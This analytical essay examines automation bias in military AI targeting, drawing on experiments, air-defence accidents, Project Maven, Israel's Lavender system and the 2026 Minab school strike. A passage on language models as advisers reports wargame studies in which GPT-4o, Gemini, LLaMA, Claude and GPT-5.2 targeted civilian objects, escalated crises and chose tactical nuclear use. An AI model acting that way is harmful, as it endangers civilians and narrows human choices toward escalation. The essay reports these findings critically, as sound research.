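The civilians came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more, and only longer training would make them more careful. However, the experiment compared people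 with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. The better evidence for a benefit comes from people who had done badly during practice. When the AI suggested a correction, their accuracy ranged from around 50 per cent among those with little background in AI to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

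Participants who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Everyone changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. People therefore relied on the machine most when they were least able to check it. That is sensible if the machine does well on hard cases, but fog over a warehouse may cause both the officer and the image-recognition model to fail.

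### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger tendency to defer. Participants played the operator of an armed drone, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

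The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that its opinions were random.

In the first experiment, 135 people met either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were 72.1 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the rounds where the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. They reversed their identification 67.3 per cent of the time when the machine disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box was almost as persuasive as the humanoid robot (65.1 against 67.9 per cent), so the effect does not depend on a face or a voice.

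These percentages count only disagreements, while the West Point figures count every easier round with AI advice, so 67 per cent and 4 per cent are not directly comparable. A difference between the tasks probably also explains much of the gap. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, but in the drone task the mark had disappeared and they had to rely on memory. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers had started out 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed them.

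Like the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, an officer with a one-line summary and no picture cannot look again, though the researchers did not intend their task to resemble real targeting.

### Attention, working memory and vigilance

Checking a recommendation takes more mental effort than accepting it. To question the label "missile store", an officer has to keep in mind the label, the age of the picture, the contents of the two intelligence reports and how a grain store would look different. Working memory, which holds information for immediate use, has room for only a few such items, and each new alert on the screen can push one out. Attention is also limited, and a coloured box around some lorries draws the officer's eyes away from the sacks on the loading dock.

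The last difficulty is that people become less vigilant during a long watch for something that seldom happens. Psychologists learned this from wartime studies of radar operators. Reliable software can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore leave fewer wrong targets in the queue but also make reviewers less likely to catch each one.

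Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Fading attention matters particularly for errors of omission. For example, an officer may never look for a school beside the warehouse if the software has not flagged one. The aircraft experiments did not measure errors of omission, so their figures leave out part of automation bias.

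### Soldiers in more realistic tests

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no evidence of automation bias, although some critics expect soldiers to approve whatever the software proposes. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract posted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (*AI for Military Support*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

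Shereshevsky's study is the best evidence that soldiers do not trust a recommendation just because it comes from a machine. But it measures their willingness to approve targets, and a soldier who is slightly more reluctant about every AI target may still be unable to tell good ones from bad. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study and calls for research into which conditions make people rely on AI more or less.

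In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 short films each, through the sights of a remote-controlled gun. A stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly soldiers, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

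The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. Its result is still consistent with those from the aircraft and drone tasks, since people resisted a machine best when they could see the evidence for themselves. But the cadets' confidence also had a drawback, because correct labels did not help them either.

### Time, stakes and explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether people review recommendations better when they have more time, as critics of hurried approval expect them to. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the average weight people gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which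 people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) shows why both results are possible. People who took longer were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more good advice, so they were more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Participants seem to have chosen how long to take, so the slower ones may also have differed in other ways. An extra ten minutes probably helps a military reviewer most when there is a recent image or an observer's report to examine.

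Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful either. *Raising the Stakes* found that people tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, whereas the Israeli soldiers became warier of AI when a strike threatened more civilians. One possible reason for the difference is that a soldier can avoid causing harm by refusing the strike, while a participant who must choose between two answers has no equally safe option.

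Explanations can help or mislead. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human sources, and the abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that a language model's explanations changed how much people relied on the AI without making their decisions more accurate. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone, and extremely persuasive explanations slowed them down. An officer who asks why the software flagged a warehouse can check the date and source of the picture, but a well-written paragraph about missile logistics may persuade the officer without helping them judge whether the software is right.

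### The Air Force's planning contests

The best support for the optimistic view comes from three experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' plans with those of human staffs. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, with no more mistakes.

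In the second experiment, the task was to work out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staffs produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

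Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Claude said the faults were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather, and that humans would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He blamed the faults on developers having just two weeks to build the tools. Such faults are hard for a reviewer to find because the rest of the plan looks competent.

In the third experiment, the machines produced clearly better plans than the human planners. Henley's Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that AI systems could produce plans in under a minute. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. Insisting on human planning would be hard to defend if a commander had to choose a plan within a minute and about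 half of the staff's plans would be unusable even after 19 minutes.

The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best of the tools from seven teams against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans, but this reveals little about how the others performed. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which Claude used in its example of a subtle fault, and staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand.

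Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and it matters for how a force divides the work. In planning, a commander needs one good plan and can ignore the other 299, so a reviewer only has to examine the few under serious consideration. In targeting, a force may strike everything on the list, so every item needs a check. The second experiment also took the targets as given, so a plan to bomb a grain store could be tactically valid in every respect.

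These results measure the quality of the plans, not how often operators caught a faulty one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began as a sceptic but came to trust the system more with experience. She found some of the AI's plans to be "about 80% solutions" and sensibly treated them as a starting point. The results don't show whether operators would keep looking for the missing 20 per cent after a month of good plans.

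### Language models as advisers

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones affect people's opinions. The officers' trust depended on technical and operational conditions and on human oversight. The survey measured attitudes, and an officer who favors oversight in a survey may still miss a bad recommendation at work.

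Tests of the models themselves give reason for caution. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 made decisions for countries. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The number of civilian strikes varied widely by model, from an average of 0.90 per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for LLaMA. The models also chose more harmful actions as a crisis went on, and the average simulated casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

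Models newer than the ones Drinkall tested still tend to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models including Claude and GPT-5.2 played through simulated nuclear crises. They were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons, and they never offered even a symbolic concession when they were losing. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models could choose from 27 actions, including negotiation, and none de-escalated over two simulated weeks.

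No human reviewed these decisions, and the models were not versions adapted for military use. The results matter for approval mainly because a reviewer might never see some of the options. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Software can also narrow the choice before the commander knows there is one. If a model proposes three ways to escalate and no way to negotiate, an officer can compare them carefully and still approve an escalation. The aircraft experiments could not detect this problem, because both possible answers were always available.

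### How far the results carry over to war

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A Maven user often sees the label first and has no earlier judgement to compare it with, which could make real reviewers easier to mislead. However, an experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were faster and about as accurate.

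The rate of wrong advice is a more serious difference. In the aircraft experiments, half the advice was wrong. Suppose a reviewer refuses nine in ten wrong recommendations and one in ten sound ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer refuses 500, and 450 of those refusals are right. If only ten are wrong, the reviewer refuses 108, and just nine of those refusals are right. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but in the second, colleagues will see that eleven in twelve refusals needlessly hold up a sound target. Such a reviewer would probably start to refuse less.

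The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants made ten or twelve decisions in each of the aircraft, drone and Australian tests. Few studies vary the number of decisions per hour, and these did not follow a reviewer through a night shift, when vigilance matters most, or give participants a superior who counted their approvals. Kahn and colleagues note that a force could also cause errors by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, even if they resist automation bias as individuals.

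For these reasons, the West Point figures are probably closer to a best case than to an estimate for a busy targeting cell. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over than their size. Officers who are good at the task will probably defer less to the machine, and military education may help them resist wrong advice, though there is no sign yet that it helps them accept good advice. Experience may teach officers where a system fails, or it may lead them to stop checking for failures if they seldom see any. Most of the participants were civilians or cadets, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

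Shereshevsky raises a concern about the number of targets that tests of single decisions cannot address. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. He imagines a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Reviewers could judge every target correctly and still approve far more destruction than before.

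## The record of air defence, early Maven and Gaza

Real operations involve conditions such as fear, fatigue and pressure from superiors for results, which short experiments leave out. They are harder to study because armed forces keep most of the records secret. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where official investigators have compared the equipment's output with what the crews believed.

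### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air defence system. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

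Aegis had tracked the flight correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation that summer, checked the crew's statements against the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily along a commercial air route and that its transponder, which identifies it by radio, had sent a civilian code. But crew members had reported that it was descending, and one operator had reported a military code. He had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment's search window on the airfield after the airliner moved away.

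Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the gun battle. The large displays in front of him did not show the aircraft's altitude. Someone had to read it from a small screen, then read it again to tell whether it was rising. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew also radioed warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and got no answer.

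Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to distort the data without knowing it. The crew had received intelligence warnings about F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and they fitted each new report to the attack they expected. On a nearby frigate, Commander David Carlson watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, so people could read the data correctly, at least when they were not in a gun battle. The incident strongly supports machine checking, because a simple program that compared the altitude readings and checked the code would have contradicted the Vincennes crew.

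### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) heading for the battery, and the operators accepted the classification.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004. They queried the Tornado's transponder, which did not reply, probably because it had lost power. They had little other information, since the battery's own voice and data links to headquarters had not yet arrived from the United States. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, which made a false match more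 likely. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft changed course. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that a person had to act before anything could fire. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although the officer had not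 thought he was deciding to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The 60 or so batteries in the field together had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board wanted more operator involvement and better ways of identifying friendly aircraft.

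An order to trust the machine would probably have saved Flight 655. It would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crews already trusted their system, and an order to be sceptical would not have helped much either, because the crew that shot it down had only a minute and no good second source to consult. On the Vincennes, the correct information was on board, and better displays or a calmer control room might have helped it reach the captain.

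### Maven's first users switched it off

Some of the people who built Maven hoped that AI would prevent mistakes of this kind. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the programme. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a team member in the book who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 argues that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Patriot shootdowns and the performance of Maven's first algorithms are evidence against the second claim.

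The Pentagon sent early Maven software to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it chose the site partly because a failure there would attract less attention. The software examined each frame of drone video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it marked nearly everything. The analysts found the markings distracting and soon stopped using the software. Kraus writes that the special operations troops disconnected it altogether.

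Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them. They adjusted details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Some of the sceptics changed their minds after an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom no analyst had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

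The analysts in Somalia reviewed the machine's output well. They had the original video and long practice at reading it, and the machine's mistakes were frequent and easy to see.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is the Airwars version of the investigation that Shabibi also wrote for The Intercept. Airwars is a British organisation that records civilian harm from reports by local people, the media and armed forces. It had tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

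| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly hurt or killed | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The apparent increase in the likelihood that a strike would hurt civilians, shown in the last row, could easily be due to chance, because there were only roughly nine such strikes in the first period and 31 in the second.

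One of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so strikes would be expected to rise if it worked, but the rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that US forces had mostly been limited to targeting suspected al-Shabaab members who threatened the United States, but could now strike anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies. Shabibi names two further causes: officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and private contractors did more of the work.

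The looser rules applied throughout the later period but only to about the last nine months of the earlier one. They alone could explain the whole increase, especially as the troops had disconnected Maven for part of the time. A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi accepts that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

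The counts also have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people doing the counting changed during the later period. That page also estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over the whole campaign. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 in only four years, so they probably include strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

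The investigation therefore does not show that Maven led to more civilian deaths, but it does mean that those who say such software protects civilians need to provide evidence. Palantir's spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Nothing in the Somali record supports this, but the record can't disprove it either, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the new rules without the software.

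### The van in Barisha

A single strike can be more informative than a count if investigators have a timeline. On 26 October 2019 US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. During the raid American aircraft, probably helicopters, attacked a van a few hundred metres away. They killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

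Most of what is known about the timing comes from a secret 2020 Pentagon report. The broadcaster NPR sued to obtain a redacted copy and analysed it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 pm troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres, and nobody tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of it, then struck the van when it kept going.

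NPR calculated that, even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At that speed the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, so the troops would have had roughly that long to decide what it was.

Maven's part in this became public only in 2026. According to Manson, whose account Shabibi follows, its software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. If she is right, the software did its job, since there was a vehicle on the road and the troops a few hundred metres ahead of it had good reason to want to know. None of the published accounts suggests that the software judged whether the men inside were fighters. People made that judgement, in the dark and in under a minute. The software had given them another vehicle to assess but had not helped them tell who was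 in it.

The official inquiry hardly tested their judgement. A pilot had taken an explosion after the first hit as a sign that the van carried weapons, but Pentagon investigators could not determine what the explosion was. There is no indication that they visited the site, and they apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with the intelligence showing that the men were combatants, but US Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

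Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* recounts that the 14-page review still concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty specialist who has since warned about AI, interpreted the evidence as an ordinary case of mistaking civilians for a threat. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but has not released the results, so whether the men were civilians remains formally in dispute.

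### A strike that nobody can trace to the software

Even when the United States admits killing a civilian, it may be unable to say whether AI was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that one of the strikes had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

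A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described, which makes the earlier statement sound much less reassuring.

The bomb hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. The car may have been the wrong target, or it may have been the right one and the mistake was in judging who was nearby. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target, so they cannot show how often Maven is wrong.

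Manson told Hendrix that when she spent time with Maven's developers in 2023 and 2024, they described a decision cycle with humans at six points. Software was replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. Humans kept the final decision to strike. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus, who quotes him, does not say whether he was confirming labels that others would check again or approving something closer to an attack.

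### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israeli officers have described quick approvals that led directly to bombing. Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. They told him about a program that marked men in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as many as 37,000 at one stage. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a separate program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men so that the air force could strike when they were at home at night with their families.

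Early in the war that began in October 2023, the army gave officers general permission to adopt Lavender's lists, according to these sources. It did not require them to find out why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and considered himself a "stamp of approval" with no added value.

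Checking that a target was male made some sense, because Hamas's armed wing does not use women as fighters and any woman on the list was an obvious mistake. But the check would miss nearly all the program's likely mistakes, which were men mistaken for militants. Abraham's sources mentioned police officers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and men using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

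The sources put the error rate at about 10 per cent, because intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. The army approved the lists on that basis. If the rate held for all 37,000, the program had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is not an estimate of deaths, because Israel did not strike everyone on the list. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a link and on the score at which the program marked a man, which the army could change.

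The sample was still a real test, and most armed forces have disclosed less about their software, but it did not remove the need to check the individual files.

The officer who described the 20 seconds said he handled dozens of targets a day. If he handled 48, his checks would have taken 16 minutes in total, whereas an eight-hour shift would have allowed ten minutes for each. He may have had other duties, but nothing in his account suggests that the enemy imposed the 20 seconds. Many of the targets were junior members at home. Another source defended the practice in testimony shared with The Guardian, arguing that in war there is no time to examine every low-ranking target and that the margin of error is worth accepting. This is an honest argument about priorities, although it was the people in the house who suffered from the errors.

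Abraham's sources said that for each junior militant the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, so identifying the militant correctly did not protect those civilians. This account closely matches Dorsey's fear that a number will replace a judgement about proportionality.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this in its published *Response as Sent to the Guardian*. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It added that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against the military advantage, and do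 not set limits on that harm by category. The military also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Parts of the IDF's account directly contradict the officers'. The two disagree on whether Lavender scored people by how closely they resembled known militants, and on whether the army set standard limits on civilian deaths or assessed each strike separately. On the checks, however, both accounts could be true, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An analyst who glances at a file for 20 seconds has examined it, but describing the examination as independent in a written rule does not make it a good one.

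Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The military had publicised this use itself. A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings rather than people as targets, and a human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the targeting unit using it generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. Half of the new targets were attacked.

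That last figure is ambiguous, because the other half may have failed a serious review or the air force may not have reached them. A study of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a fault that reviewers would have struggled to see. The system had plenty of data on what was a target but lacked data on what was not. Analysts had discarded the intelligence on the candidates they rejected, which would have been the best available training material for the software.

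### What later reporting has added

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify claims about these systems unless the military opens them to inspection, which it has not done. RUSI nevertheless judged from the available evidence that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

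The testimony about civilian limits has since gained support. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said they remained lawful. The 20-second checks have no comparable confirmation and still rest on what a few officers told Abraham. Their accounts are detailed, and they had little to gain from describing their own work as worthless, but nobody has published logs of how long officers spent on each file or how many names they refused.

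In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted some 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The database would omit fighters whom Israel had not identified, and it cannot show how many of the other dead were killed because a program marked the wrong man. Many may have died beside a correctly identified fighter, in strikes where the officer who approved the target expected civilian deaths.

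Shereshevsky's finding that Israeli personnel trusted human sources more than software is consistent with the testimony. Abraham's sources said the army had told officers they did not need to check the list. They did not describe officers who were themselves strongly inclined to trust the machine. A reviewer's caution has little effect when superiors have already accepted the list.

According to internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, software aboard Israeli drones now detects and classifies targets in flight and determines whether to pass the information to commanders and troops. Haaretz reported that drones with these capabilities had operated over Gaza, Lebanon and Iran. Officers on the ground can therefore question only the detections that the software sends them.

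## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence had listed the building for years as part of a naval base. Reviewers had years to find out that it was a school, unlike the troops at Barisha, who had less than a minute to decide what a moving van was. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the targeting comes from unnamed officials.

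### How the record went wrong

The building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects Iran's ruling system. It became a fenced school more than a decade ago, according to the news agency AP. Maps have marked it as a school since at least 2013, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises further details from a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September. By 2017, builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, playground markings and rows for school assembly. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

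The base, a few yards from the school, stayed in use. The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that the school was on the same block as buildings of the Guard's navy, a top target for US forces. The American record was therefore correct about the base except for one building in it.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the change, but accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, whereas The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst flagged changes at the site. The difference matters because a note identifying a building as a school should stop a strike, while a note that a site has changed only gives someone a reason to look again.

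The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the remark never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. In a published letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, is years late in replacing it with a more automated one. In 2020, Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

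### The strike and the death toll

Saturday, 28 February, was a school day in Iran. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when news came that bombing had begun in Tehran at about 9:40. Staff phoned parents to collect their children. AP reported that one father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their father was on his way, and that he heard the explosions ten minutes later.

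Torpey reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, though AP could not verify the number. Amnesty International UK said that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the compound. If so, someone had probably chosen the school building as an aimpoint, and the children were not killed by a missile that had missed the base.

Airwars, which spent months checking identities, has made the most careful count of the dead. AP reports that Airwars identified 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 members of staff. Airwars puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gives at least 165, Klare gives more than 170, and Bloomberg Government's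 *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. An exact total may never emerge, because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable and Iran has published no list of names.

President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. A day later the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) notes that Reuters had already reported that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours. Trump was still denying US responsibility in the summer, and the US government has not publicly accepted it.

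### Whether people or software were to blame

In one of the first explanations, The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for such lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti also reported that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a deliberate target.

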